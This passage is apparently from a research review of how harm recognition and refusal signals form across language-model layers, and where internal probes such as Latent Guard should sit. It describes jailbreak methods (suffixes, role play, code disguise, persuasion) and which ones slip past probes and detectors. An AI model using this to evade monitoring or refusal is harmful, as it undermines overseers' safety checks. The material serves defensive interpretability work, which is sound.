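Olmo 3 7B is an open model with published checkpoints from throughout its training, so researchers could directly test how much a score depends on wording. They compared seven categories of harmful prompts, such as violence, privacy violation and financial crime, with harmless instructions. They computed a harmfulness direction at layer 15, just below the middle of the model, in 39 checkpoints, including one from before training.

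In that untrained model, the AUROC was already around 0.9. Random weights cannot encode an understanding of harm, so the score must have come from differences in the text itself. The researchers then used a language model to reword the test prompts without changing their meaning. Scores at the early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories. They stayed close to the maximum for violence and privacy, which suggests that the rewording left other clues, perhaps in sentence structure or formatting.

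This experiment varied how much training the model had received but kept the layer fixed, so it doesn't show at which layer meaning takes over from vocabulary. It does show that a probe can score about 0.9 without any understanding of harm, so a high score in an early layer of a trained model could also come from vocabulary. After the model's final stages of training, scores on the reworded prompts were high again. The trained model's middle layers evidently held some information that didn't depend on the original wording, although some of the remaining clues may have contributed to the scores.

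The token position also affects how easily a probe can use vocabulary. Jiao and colleagues averaged over all tokens, so even their probes on the earliest layers had full access to the words, yet probes on the middle layers still did better. On those benchmarks, the middle layers seem to have added something that a linear probe could not get from the words alone.

### Readable information that the model does not use

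A probe shows that hidden states differ between two groups of texts, but it does not show that the model uses the difference. Liu and colleagues make this point about their own probes.

Jiao and Anderson give an example of information that is readable but has no effect on the answer. They studied guard models, which label a text safe or unsafe, using pairs of agent transcripts with identical messages and final actions. The only difference was that one transcript lacked some information in the description of the tool that the agent called, which made the call unsafe. The guards' verdicts ranked the two transcripts no better than chance. But a direction at the best layer inside the guards ranked the unsafe transcript higher in up to 94% of pairs, and in up to 98% in general-purpose models. When the researchers removed the same information from the description of a tool that the agent never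 called, the ranking fell to near chance, so the direction was not simply detecting missing text.

An external check may work even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. A word that reliably accompanies harm is enough to flag a request, even if it plays no part in the model's decision to refuse. But people can ask for the same thing in other words. A probe that does well on plain requests at layer 8 may be detecting vocabulary, so its success does not rule out that harm becomes readable only in later layers when it depends on how the words combine.

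### What a high average can hide

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss harmful requests as well as raise false alarms. Suppose a developer tests a probe on 1,000 harmless prompts and 1,000 harmful ones. Twenty of the harmless prompts, perhaps questions from crime novelists, score higher than every harmful prompt, and the other 980 score lower, so the AUROC is 0.98. If the developer allows false positives on only 1% of harmless prompts, the threshold must fall among those twenty scores, and the probe catches none of the harmful prompts.

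Sim and Park's results show a milder version of the same effect in real probes. Their best single-layer probes had an average AUROC of 0.941 but caught only 34% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate and 69% at 5%. Sim and Park attribute the high average largely to easy prompts with obvious wording. They had set aside three benchmarks in advance as a harder test, with more data from real users and human labellers. On these, the best layer had an AUROC of 0.868 and caught 20% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate.

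The choice of layer made much less difference than the choice of data. Using the last layer instead of the best one lowered average AUROC by 0.008, while moving to the harder benchmarks lowered it by 0.073 and moving to a benchmark absent from the training data lowered it by 0.099. On the harder benchmarks, the last layer did slightly better than the supposedly best layer in the two smaller Llama models. Tuning the layer on easy data may therefore not help a developer catch difficult requests.

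### How deep a check must sit

When a request's wording alone shows that it is harmful, there may be no meaningful minimum depth for detecting it. A probe that reads all the tokens can catch many such requests at the embedding layer, and one that reads only the last token can do so once attention has carried information about the earlier words to that position. Zhou and colleagues' classifiers succeed after only a few layers, which is consistent with this. At such depths, though, a check may offer little more than a filter that counts words.

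For plain requests, a single check can sensibly go at about 50% to 60% of depth, which is layers 16 to 19 in a 32-layer model or 18 to 22 in a 36-layer one. The best layer for agent transcripts in Qwen3-4B was at 61%, and the Olmo researchers chose layer 15 of 32 (47%) because it had the highest AUROC in the finished model. Liu and colleagues report strong separation at roughly 50% to 70% in several model families. Some kinds of harm may need a check in the upper part of this range. Mohammad and Bayazıt recorded the first layer at which a prompt's harm score passed a fixed high threshold, and for prompts involving social stereotypes this was typically around layer 19 of 32 (59%). A check at layer 8 (25%) would be a poor choice for such prompts if it relied on the same signal.

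This range is a rule of thumb based on fairly weak evidence. Probes tend to do best there, but a somewhat earlier check might do almost as well. The studies that locate a best layer mostly used models with four to eight billion parameters, and several of the data sets mix plain requests with disguised ones, or with responses and agent transcripts. Sim and Park tested models of up to 70 billion parameters, but their averages compare the best layer with the last without showing how far up the best layer was.

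Plotting the curve for pairs of requests that use nearly the same words, only one of them harmful, would give a firmer figure. The closest available evidence comes from Jiao and Anderson's paired transcripts, where vocabulary could explain little of the difference. There too, the signal was strongest in the intermediate layers and weakened towards the last.

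## What happens to jailbreak prompts on their way through the layers

Successful jailbreaks test late formation and late override more directly than plain harmful requests, which the probe usually flags and the model usually refuses. When a jailbreak gets the model to comply, the probe's scores at each layer may show why. Scores that start low and rise in later layers would point to late formation, while scores that are already high in the early or middle layers would point to late override. A jailbreak could also score low at every layer, in which case moving the check to another layer would not help.

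Researchers have reported all three patterns, sometimes for the same jailbreak method in the same model. These results conflict less than they first appear to, because the studies used very different probes, training data and measures.

### Jailbreaks that score as safe in the early layers

The main evidence for late formation comes from He and colleagues, who applied seven jailbreak methods to five Llama and Vicuna chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. To train their probes, they had GPT-4 rewrite each plain harmful request as a harmless counterpart, so that "how to steal personal information" became "how to protect personal information". Because the harmful and harmless prompts cover the same topics, a probe cannot succeed by detecting the topic alone. They sampled 400 prompts, set aside 30% for testing, and trained three kinds of probe on the last token's hidden state at every layer.

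Most jailbreaks scored as safe in roughly the first ten layers. In later layers, the scores varied by method. In Llama-2-7B, requests disguised as code, as a routine task such as filling in a table, or as part of a fictional scene scored as safe at every layer. Prompts reworded by a second language model or evolved by an automatic search scored as harmful in the final layers. On a simple reading, a check at layer 8 of this 32-layer model would miss most of these jailbreaks, and a check at layer 30 would catch only some types.

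Even on plain prompts, the probes did worst in the early layers. Their accuracy in Llama-2-7B approached 99% only around layer 10. If a probe at layer 4 cannot yet distinguish stealing information from protecting it, a low score for a disguised request at that layer is weak evidence that the disguise hid anything. Poor accuracy does not explain why most errors on jailbreaks went in the same direction. But a two-class probe has to assign every input to one class, and it may simply classify unfamiliar text as safe.

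It is also unclear whether these probes measured harm. He and colleagues interpreted them with the logit lens, which applies the model's output vocabulary matrix to an intermediate vector to find the words the vector makes most likely. For two of the three kinds of probe, the safe direction produced words such as "Sure", and the harmful direction produced "Sorry" and "cannot". He and colleagues took this to confirm that the directions represent safety. But the probes could equally have measured whether the model was about to refuse, which Zhao, Huang and colleagues found encoded in hidden states at the end of the chat template. In that case, a low score for a successful jailbreak would partly just show that the model did not refuse.

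The model's replies fit this explanation. Some jailbreaks produced replies that began with an apology and then supplied the harmful content. He and colleagues found that these prompts scored as less safe on the probe than others with a similar effect on the model's internal components. The probe's score may therefore reflect the reply's first words better than whether the model eventually complies.

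He et al. also traced refusals to individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block. In Llama-2-7B, one head in layer 21 contributed most to refusal words, and one in layer 26 contributed most to affirmative words. They scaled each head's activity relative to a baseline, so that a value of 1 is the first head's activity on plain harmful prompts and the second head's activity on safe prompts.

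| Prompt type | Refusal head, layer 21 | Affirmation head, layer 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Nested fiction | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Optimised suffix | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Rewording by a second model | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Automatically evolved prompt | 0.76 | 0.02 |

For nested fiction, both heads behaved almost as they did for a safe request, which is consistent with the model failing to recognise the harm. With an optimised suffix, a string that a search algorithm adds to the request, the refusal head was as active as for a plain harmful request, but the affirmation head, five layers higher, was almost as active as for a safe one. When He and colleagues decoded an example of this type, "Sorry" and "Sure" were both among the top five words, and "Sure" dominated in the last few layers. This looks like late override, although the same study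 also provides the best evidence for late formation.

### Jailbreaks that stand out early and still succeed

Zhou and colleagues studied all five of these models and others with up to 70 billion parameters. They used three of He and colleagues' seven jailbreak methods. For nested fiction in Llama-2-7B, He and colleagues' probes scored these prompts as safe at every layer, whereas Zhou and colleagues' classifiers identified jailbreaks within a few layers. The model and jailbreak method were the same in both studies, so neither can explain the difference.

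The classifiers had to sort prompts into three classes: normal, malicious and jailbreak. At the embedding layer, they were right about a third of the time, the same as guessing. After one layer, a small neural network was right at least 97% of the time in every chat model tested. A linear classifier was right 85% of the time in Llama-2-7B and 32% in one Mistral model, but reached at least 97% in every model by the sixth layer. In the Mistral model, the information may have been present before a linear classifier could use it, or the classifier's default settings may have suited that layer badly.

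Zhou and colleagues decoded the middle layers with the logit lens. Between about layers 16 and 24, normal requests produced affirmative words, while malicious ones produced negative words or typical openings of refusals. Jailbreaks produced a mixture, or mostly affirmative words. Later layers can also restore a refusal that a jailbreak has weakened. In models with stronger safety training, the jailbreak's effect was sometimes too weak to last, and refusal words became dominant again in the later layers.

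Zhou and colleagues then imitated the disturbance. While a model processed a plain malicious request, they replaced the last token's hidden state at a middle layer with one from a normal request, but only for the first token of the reply. The share of malicious requests that the model answered rose from 11.4% to 78.8% in Vicuna-7B and from 0.2% to 23.6% in Llama-3-8B, but only from zero to 1.7% in Llama-2-7B. In the first two models, the later layers often failed to restore the refusal from the rest of the prompt, whose hidden states were unchanged up to that layer.

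The experiment shows that a change in the middle of the network can be enough to produce compliance. Jailbreaks may not cause the same change, because the replacement removed everything at that position, including any harm signal. A check on an earlier layer would have scored the original malicious request as usual.

Liu and colleagues compare recognition and refusal more directly. Semantic disguises, such as role play, cut refusals by 41% but lowered mid-layer probe performance by only 6%. If the probes detected harm, most of the prompts that the model stopped refusing would be cases of late override. But the probes were trained to tell sexual captions from cosy home scenes, so they may flag anything unlike a cosy home scene, which a disguised prompt would still be. The probes' scores on harmless requests in the same disguises would show whether this happened.

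The layer-by-layer results are more informative, because a tendency to flag everything would not by itself produce different patterns for different disguises. When the disguise came before the request, detection in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B was high in the early layers and fell sharply in the deeper ones. When the disguise came after the request, detection fell mainly in the middle layers. A check in the upper layers would therefore miss many prompts that begin with the disguise and that an early check would catch, which is the opposite of what late formation predicts.

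One possible explanation is that these probes read only the last token. Text placed before a request leaves the request's final words unchanged, so the last token's state may change little until attention has brought in more of the context. Text placed after the request changes the last token itself and moves the request further from it.

### Falling similarity and lost harm signals

Liu and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between each disguised prompt's hidden state and that of the original request, which the model had refused. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, similarity for semantic disguises was about 0.7 to 0.8 from the earliest layers and stayed fairly level through the middle layers. It fell below 0.6 after layer 25. They concluded that the decisive override of refusal happens in the late layers.

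Falling similarity between hidden states does not imply a weaker harm signal. Suppose a hidden state has three numbers, and the first measures harm. If the original request gives (1, 2, 0) and the disguised one gives (1, 0, 2), their cosine similarity is only 0.2, although the harm signal is the same. If they give (1, 5, 0) and (0, 5, 0) instead, the similarity is about 0.98, although the disguised request has no harm signal. The last layers also prepare the next token, so two prompts should diverge there whenever one reply starts with "Sorry" and the other with "Sure".

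In both models that Liu and colleagues reported, prompts with all four kinds of disguise remained closer to the harmful originals than to matched harmless prompts, averaged over all layers. For semantic disguises in Qwen2.5-7B, the average distance was 0.26 from the harmful original and 0.33 from the harmless match. This is only slight evidence that the harmful content survives, because a disguised prompt also shares wording with its original.

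The most striking late decline comes from Hoffend (2025), a student who tested the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B and published the results on the forum LessWrong. The experiment used 300 sets of three prompts: a base prompt, a variant with harmful intent, and a harmless paraphrase of the base. At each layer, the score was

score = distance(base, variant) − distance(base, paraphrase)

where distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity. For ordinary harmful requests, the score climbed until layers 75 to 77 and then fell by 6% to 13% before the output. For the 60 jailbreaks, it peaked at layer 66 and then fell by 51%.

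Hoffend considers override a possible but not established explanation. The experiment covered only one model. It did not include harmless prompts with jailbreak formatting, so the unusual formatting could have caused the whole pattern. Hoffend also did not intervene on the hidden states to test whether the decline affects the answer.

The base prompt is another problem. In Hoffend's sample jailbreak, the base is a question about breaking into a car, and the variant puts a fake system instruction in front of the same question. Both prompts contain the same request, so the score for this pair measures the effect of the wrapper. A late fall in the score would then mean that the model's states for the two prompts became more alike, perhaps because the later layers responded to the shared request. If the other jailbreaks followed the same design, the 51% fall is not evidence that the model lost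 a harm signal.

Mohammad and Bayazıt tracked a harm signal directly in four models with seven or eight billion parameters and found no such late decline, even for jailbreaks. Their models were much smaller than Hoffend's, but their measure was closer to the quantity in dispute.

### Effects in the lowest and the highest layers

Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, attributed the disagreement about depth to small samples. They collected 32,507 prompts, including 3,951 jailbreaks from seven methods, and examined the last token's hidden states in Vicuna-7B. In the low layers, jailbreaks had already moved outside the region occupied by plain harmful prompts. The shift was largest in the low and middle layers, and the jailbreaks partly overlapped with that region again in the deepest layers.

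They also repeated He and colleagues' experiment with more prompts. Most jailbreaks had fallen on the harmless side with 100 prompts of each type, but about half fell on the harmful side with 5,000 harmless and harmful prompts. This would greatly weaken the case for late formation if only the sample size had changed, but He and colleagues took their harmful prompts from a collection of only 520, so most of the additional ones must have come from elsewhere. The comparison also relied on a two-dimensional projection of states with thousands of dimensions, and groups that overlap in such a projection can still be separate in the full space.

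Gao and colleagues tried to measure how easily a change at each layer could defeat refusal by pushing hidden states in random directions, and found that a shorter push was enough in the lower layers. But hidden states usually grow longer with depth because each layer adds to them, so a push of a given length is a larger relative disturbance in the lower layers. The team then built a defence that limits extreme values at selected layers. For Llama-2, an automatic search chose layers 2 and 12, but it had started from those same layers, so the result is weak evidence that they matter most.

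Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, found important layers at both ends of the network. They removed blocks of consecutive layers until a model answered plain harmful requests it had refused before. These blocks were mostly early, around layers 4 to 6 in Llama-2-7B and 2 to 6 in Mistral-7B. For jailbreaks, they used the logit lens to calculate each layer's probability for the token the model eventually produced, divided by that layer's highest probability for any token. This ratio was above 0.5 mainly in the last few layers, while some other layers still gave refusal words a relatively high probability.

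The second result resembles late override, since refusal is still readable at some layers when compliance dominates the top layers. But the measure almost guarantees a late peak, because the model's chosen token is normally the most probable one at the last layer, which makes the ratio 1 for jailbreaks and harmless prompts alike. The refusal words that persist in other layers are therefore stronger evidence for override than the depth at which compliance appears.

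| Study | Measure | Depth of the effect | Reading it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Probes trained on plain prompts | Safe scores in about the first 10 layers, then differences by type | Late formation for some types, no recognition for others |
| Zhou and colleagues | Classifiers with jailbreaks as a third class; logit lens | Separation within a few layers, disturbance at about layers 16 to 24 | Late override |
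| Liu and colleagues | Probe scores, refusals and cosine similarity | Similarity falls after layer 25 of 28 | Late override, with doubts about the probes |
| Hoffend | Differences in cosine distance | Peak at layer 66 of 80, then a 51% fall | Late override, very weakly |
| Gao and colleagues | Projected positions of hidden states | Largest shift in low and middle layers | An early change that could hide harm from a check |
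| Zhao and colleagues | Layer removal; logit lens | Early for plain refusals, last layers for jailbreak compliance | Late override of refusal |

A jailbreak may affect more than one layer. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) describes small, local differences between jailbreaks and harmless prompts at several layers. Skipping the outputs of layers that looked most affected stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks, while 94 of 100 harmless prompts still worked. The 78 include cases of disrupted output, so some jailbreaks may have failed because the model no longer worked properly on them.

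### Differences between types of jailbreak

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether jailbreaks differ in how they affect a model's recognition of harm and its refusal. They derived a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. They read the harmfulness direction at the end of the request and the refusal direction at the end of the chat template. They then compared three kinds of successful jailbreak at layer 27 of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B.

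Persona framing, which asks the model to play a character without restrictions, left the harm signal in place but suppressed the refusal signal. When a second model reworded the request, the harm signal was negative and the refusal signal was active. Disguising the request as code suppressed both. The same patterns held across the other layers where the two directions were distinct.

Only persona framing clearly fits late override. With code disguise, an external check that measures harm would give a low score even at layer 27, so moving the check from the middle of the network to near the top might help little. The reworded prompts are harder to classify because the model answered them despite an active refusal signal.

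These results also help to interpret He and colleagues' probes. Both studies used the same rewording method. The probes scored the reworded prompts as harmful in the final layers, whereas Chua and colleagues found a negative harm signal. The two findings agree if the probes mainly measured refusal, because Chua and colleagues found an active refusal signal for those prompts. Both studies also found that disguising a request as code left little trace of harm or refusal at the end of the prompt.

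Harm can become readable again once the model starts to answer. Chua and colleagues averaged hidden states over the first 32 tokens of the reply and found strong harm and refusal signals for persona framing and rewording. For code disguise, the signals were moderate but still distinct from those of harmless replies. The model continued answering despite these signals. For the reworded prompts, harmful meaning thus formed late in the sequence of tokens, where the more explicit text of the reply made it readable without a higher layer.

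Differences between jailbreaks explain a good deal, but not why He et al. and Zhou et al. reached opposite results with overlapping methods and models.

### What the probe learned to separate

A difference in training data better explains that conflict, since only Zhou and colleagues trained their classifiers on jailbreaks. Those classifiers could have relied on the jailbreaks' length, their layout or the odd characters of an optimised suffix, because the experiment included no harmless requests with the same features. High accuracy at layer 3 therefore shows that jailbreaks are recognisable there, but does not show that harm is readable.

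Mohammad and Bayazıt trained their detector on WildGuardMix, which includes both adversarial and plain prompts, and their results resemble those of Zhou and colleagues. The harm score for jailbreaks typically passed a high threshold at about layer 7, twelve layers earlier than for prompts about social stereotypes. This is hard to reconcile with Mohammad and Bayazıt's description of scores as near zero up to about layer 8, but it is much earlier than the recognition that He and colleagues reported.

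Some of the early signal probably came from vocabulary. On a benchmark of jailbreaks, Mohammad and Bayazıt's detector reached an F1 of 98.4 in OLMo2-7B, while a linear classifier that used only the embeddings reached 94.2. The gap was larger in Llama-3.1-8B, where the scores were 95.8 and 79.4. Jailbreak wrappers often use recognisable phrases, and a classifier trained on enough of them can do well before the model has combined any words. Zhang and colleagues got weaker results in shallow layers with disguised prompts, which suggests that early success also depends on the disguises and the harmless prompts in the data.

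The choice of harmless prompts can change the result. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) compared harmful and safe prompts by trends in entropy, a measure of uncertainty, at layer 22 of Llama-3.1-8B. The two groups separated less clearly when the safe prompts dealt with sensitive subjects than when they were routine requests to an assistant. One prompt labeled safe asked for an email that would get a user to enter login credentials, so questionable labels may explain part of the overlap. A study that compares elaborate jailbreaks with routine requests is likely to find a difference at an earlier layer than one that compares them with equally elaborate harmless prompts.

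### Harm at an earlier token

Some failures may come from token position rather than depth. Most of the studies above read only the last token, and a jailbreak can put a lot of text between the harmful request and that token. *Before the Last Token* (Doda, 2026) kept the same probe but changed the position it read.

Doda used three models with seven or eight billion parameters and trained the probes only on plain harmful and harmless prompts. Doda then tested the probes on new harmful requests, both alone and inside standard jailbreak templates, so any drop in detection came from the templates. Doda measured false positives on the harmless questions in XSTest. All figures are percentages.

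| Model | Plain requests caught | Jailbreaks caught at last token | False positives at last token | Jailbreaks caught by sequence model | False positives of sequence model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 95.0 | 72.2 | 23.0 | 98.1 | 9.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.6 | 86.9 | 32.5 | 97.0 | 15.0 |
| OLMo3-7B | 95.0 | 63.6 | 36.0 | 97.0 | 6.0 |

The last-token probes missed 696 jailbreaks across the three models. In all 279 where Doda could locate the original request inside the wrapped prompt, the same probe gave a high score at the request's tokens, but the score had fallen by the end of the prompt. On this evidence, the harm was already detectable without further layers, and the check missed it because it used only the last token.

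False positives weaken that conclusion. When Doda took the highest score at any token, the probe flagged every jailbreak, but it also flagged every harmless XSTest prompt. In Llama, harmless prompts averaged 0.998 at their highest-scoring token and 0.229 at their last. Because harmless prompts also score high somewhere, a high score at the tokens of a harmful request may mean little. The test would be more convincing if harmless requests in the same templates scored lower at the corresponding tokens.

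Doda's alternative was to look at how the hidden states change over the whole user message. The method first compresses each token's state to 64 numbers. It then fits two hidden Markov models, which describe sequences that move between a small number of unobserved conditions. One learns from plain harmful prompts and the other from plain harmless ones. A new prompt with T tokens and compressed states z gets the score

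s(z) = (1/T) · [log p_harmful(z) − log p_harmless(z)]

where the two p's are the probabilities that the models assign to the sequence. A higher score means that the sequence looks more like a harmful prompt. Dividing by T keeps long prompts from getting extreme scores merely because of their length.

With a threshold chosen only on plain prompts, the method recovered 652 of the 696 missed jailbreaks and produced far fewer false positives on XSTest than the last-token probes. This is better evidence that other token positions contain useful information, but it is not conclusive because the XSTest questions had no jailbreak templates around them. The method could have responded partly to the templates, which might resemble harmful training prompts more than harmless ones for reasons unrelated to the request. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool and leaves tests with jailbreaks of controlled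 length to future work.

### How both readings can hold for one prompt

Doda's analysis of the last-token probes also suggests how late formation and late override can both seem true of the same hidden state. Each probe first reduces the state to 64 weighted sums, so it can detect differences only along 64 directions. For a difference d between two groups of prompts, the share that the probe can detect is

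E(d) = ‖Πd‖² / ‖d‖²

where Πd is the part of d that lies along those directions, and ‖·‖ is a vector's length. For plain harmful and harmless prompts, the share was 9.0% to 12.6%. For missed jailbreaks and harmless prompts, it was only 2.4% to 3.5%. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, 64 random directions would capture about 1.6% on average.

The missed jailbreaks did differ from harmless prompts at the last token, but almost all of the difference was in directions the probe did not use. Widening the probe from 64 to 1,024 directions did not reliably improve detection, which rose from 72.2% to 78.0% in Llama, barely changed in Mistral, and fell from 63.6% to 55.7% in OLMo3. A larger probe still learns only from its training examples, and plain prompts do little to train it to use the directions that distinguish jailbreaks.

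If hidden states at layer 8 have the same structure, a probe trained on plain prompts would miss the jailbreak there, and a higher layer might move it closer to the plain harmful prompts used to train the probe. That would look like late formation. A classifier trained on jailbreaks could use the remaining difference at layer 8 to flag the same prompt. If the model then complied, that would look like late override. The results of He and colleagues and of Zhou and colleagues could therefore both accurately describe the same computation.

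Much of the remaining difference may come from templates rather than from harm, because Doda's missed jailbreaks were wrapped in them and the harmless training prompts were not. A developer could probably improve a layer-8 check by adding jailbreaks to its training data, without moving the check to a later layer. But the data would also need harmless requests in the same templates, or the check might learn to flag anyone who asks the model to play a character.

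## What steering experiments show about recognition and refusal

Steering experiments suggest that chat models use partly separate signals for recognising harm and for refusing. Some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal but leave the recognition signal largely intact, while others weaken both.

### Changing a signal instead of reading it

The layers above a probe may never use what it detects, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes in a review of interpretability research. A steering experiment tests whether they do. It replaces the hidden state h(x) at the probed layer with

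h(x) + αv

where v is a direction and α sets the strength of the push, and then lets the later layers run as usual. If the answer changes, those layers must respond to v.

The layer where a probe works best can be one where steering has no effect. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), probes best decoded a model's representation of its user's expertise at layer 8. Changing the representation there did not affect the output, but the same change past the network's midpoint had most of the expected effect. The experiment covered one model and 28 base conversations. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping some middle-layer hidden states in image models that count objects changed the count, although probes could decode little about the count there.

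Something similar happens with refusal. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaced the part of the hidden state typical of harmful prompts with its harmless counterpart. Making this replacement at the layers that separated the two kinds of prompt most clearly got a Gemma model to comply with only 22% of harmful prompts and a Llama model with only 16%.

Steering experiments can also mislead. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction may disrupt a model, so a good experiment compares the effect of v with the effects of random vectors of the same length. When researchers remove a signal instead of adding one, they also need to remove all of it and leave unrelated information intact, a requirement that *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) draws from earlier work.

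### A single direction for refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged each model's hidden states over 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and took the difference:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

They did this at every layer and for each template token after the instruction, and kept the vector r that controlled refusal best on separate validation prompts. Removing the component along r throughout the network largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, while adding r at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

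The yoga reply shows why the result is hard to interpret. The added vector might have made the model treat yoga as dangerous, or it might have triggered a refusal that the model then explained. Arditi and colleagues named r the refusal direction for its effect, and acknowledged that it could represent "harm" or "danger" instead.

Whether r represents harm or refusal affects how we interpret jailbreaks. Arditi and colleagues tested one optimised suffix on 128 harmful instructions in a small Qwen model. The suffix reduced the strength of r at the last token to about the level of harmless instructions, whereas random suffixes of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to r shifted their attention from the instruction to the suffix. If r represents harm, the suffix kept the model from recognising the request as harmful, but if r represents refusal, the model may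 have recognised the harm and answered anyway.

Refusal is also less uniform than a single direction implies. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for safety and for lack of ability, and found that they point different ways. Steering along any of them had a similar overall effect, which the paper attributes to a shared core.

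### Two positions, two directions

To separate harm from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues first deleted the template tokens after the request. This made all three models they tested refuse fewer harmful instructions.

| Model | Refused with template tokens (%) | Refused without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 | 85.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96.0 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 98.0 | 81.3 |

The drop suggests that part of the refusal forms only once the model reaches the template.

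Next, Zhao and colleagues computed two averages at each layer, one over harmful instructions that the model refused and one over harmless instructions that it answered. They did this separately for the end of the request and the end of the template. A new prompt with hidden state h gets the score

s = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_answered harmless)

which is positive if h is closer to the first average. Ordinary prompts cannot show whether s follows harm or refusal, because the two go together. The informative cases are the model's mistakes. At the end of the request, harmful instructions that the model had answered mostly scored positive, and harmless ones that it had refused mostly scored negative, so s followed harm. At the end of the template the signs were reversed. The reversal appeared in the early layers of Llama-3 and Qwen2 but only in later layers of Llama-2.

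The choice of prompts may explain part of this pattern. The harmless prompts that the models refused came from XSTest, as did some of the prompts used to compute the harmless average, so the two sets could resemble each other in form. Readings at the end of a request are also sensitive to its final token. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), that token explained the harm readings in 71 of 75 training runs. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) found that a classifier based only on whether a prompt ended in punctuation separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC above 0.99. Zhao and colleagues also used both of these collections.

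Steering offers a way around this problem, since pushing a model along a "full stop" direction should not make it treat a request as dangerous. Zhao and colleagues defined two directions at each layer:

v_harm = μ_harmful − μ_harmless, at the end of the request

v_refuse = μ_refused − μ_answered, at the end of the template

In Llama-2, the cosine similarity between v_harm and v_refuse averaged only about 0.1, but adding either one to harmless instructions could produce refusals. In Llama-3, adding v_harm at layer 9, its best layer, produced refusals for 94% of instructions, and adding v_refuse at layer 11 produced them for all instructions. v_harm was much less effective in the other two models. A refusal alone is therefore not enough to determine which signal caused it.

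### Asking the model for a judgement

To tell the two directions apart, Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which recognising harm leads to an affirmative answer. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. They then steered the hidden states and recorded whether the answer changed.

| Request | Steering | Answer without steering | Usual effect of steering |
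|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Towards harm | No | Changes to "Certainly" |
| Harmless | Towards refusal | No | Stays "No" |
| Harmful | Away from harm | Certainly | Changes to "No" |
| Harmful | Away from refusal | Certainly | Stays "Certainly" |

Steering along v_harm changed the judgement in both directions, while steering along v_refuse mostly favoured one kind of word, whatever the request. For example, steering away from refusal on harmless requests tended to produce "Certainly", even though the requests were no more dangerous than before.

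The comparison was not quite even, because Zhao and colleagues applied the two directions to different tokens. They added v_harm only to the tokens before the question, but added v_refuse to the whole input, including the template, because it had almost no effect when confined to the request. When both directions were limited in this way, v_harm changed the model's judgement and v_refuse did very little. This still distinguishes the two, but their opposite effects partly reflect where v_refuse was applied. Zhao and colleagues also varied the wording of the question between models, because some models ignored it and answered the original request.

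*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) later replicated the result only in part. Steering along a harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the answers from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. It first appeared to reverse 23% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in a stricter test, which used pushes of equal length and a random direction for comparison, steering reversed none and moved the answers towards "safe". The causal evidence for a harmfulness direction thus comes from a handful of models, and the size of the effect depends on how researchers apply the push.

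The harmfulness direction also varies more between categories of harm than the refusal direction does. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the corresponding refusal directions. Zhao and colleagues then steered harmful requests from this category away from harm. The model answered "No" every time when they used the category's own direction, but for only 32% of requests when they used the direction for political campaigning and 52% when they used the average direction over all categories. A probe trained on a few kinds of harm may therefore miss others.

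Later layers can sometimes connect these separate signals. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) took the harm signal for each category and removed whatever it shared with general harm. Adding the remainder at one layer could still strengthen the general harm signal in later layers. A check that read only the general direction at the layer where the remainder was added would detect nothing, even if the general signal grew stronger later. This is a small-scale example of late formation, although the researchers added the remainder themselves.

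### Which signal a jailbreak changes

Zhao and colleagues scored successful jailbreaks for harm at the end of the request and for refusal at the end of the template, averaging s over all layers. Jailbreaks that used an optimised suffix or a ready-made role-play template generally had negative refusal scores, but some kept high harm scores. Requests reworded to be persuasive sometimes had negative harm scores as well. These differences broadly match those Chua and colleagues found between types of jailbreak.

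The harm score also serves as a detector, Latent Guard, which flags a request if its average score is above zero. Zhao and colleagues tested it on jailbreaks that had succeeded against each model. The table gives the percentage Latent Guard flagged, with the result for Llama Guard 3, a separate eight-billion-parameter safety classifier, in brackets.

| Model | Optimised suffix | Role-play template | Persuasion |
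|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 100.0 (100.0) | 100.0 (76.0) | 41.6 (0.0) |
| Llama-3-8B | 91.0 (99.2) | 100.0 (50.0) | 65.0 (6.8) |
| Qwen2-7B | 100.0 (97.8) | 53.5 (91.4) | 75.0 (17.8) |

In Llama-2, the suffixes and templates bypassed refusal but never the detector, as expected under late override. Persuasion bypassed both in more than half of the cases, so some jailbreaks do change the recognition signal, at least as this detector measures it. An external check that uses the same signal would miss them too. In Qwen2, by contrast, the detector caught persuasion more easily than templates, so a jailbreak's type alone does not determine which signal it will affect.

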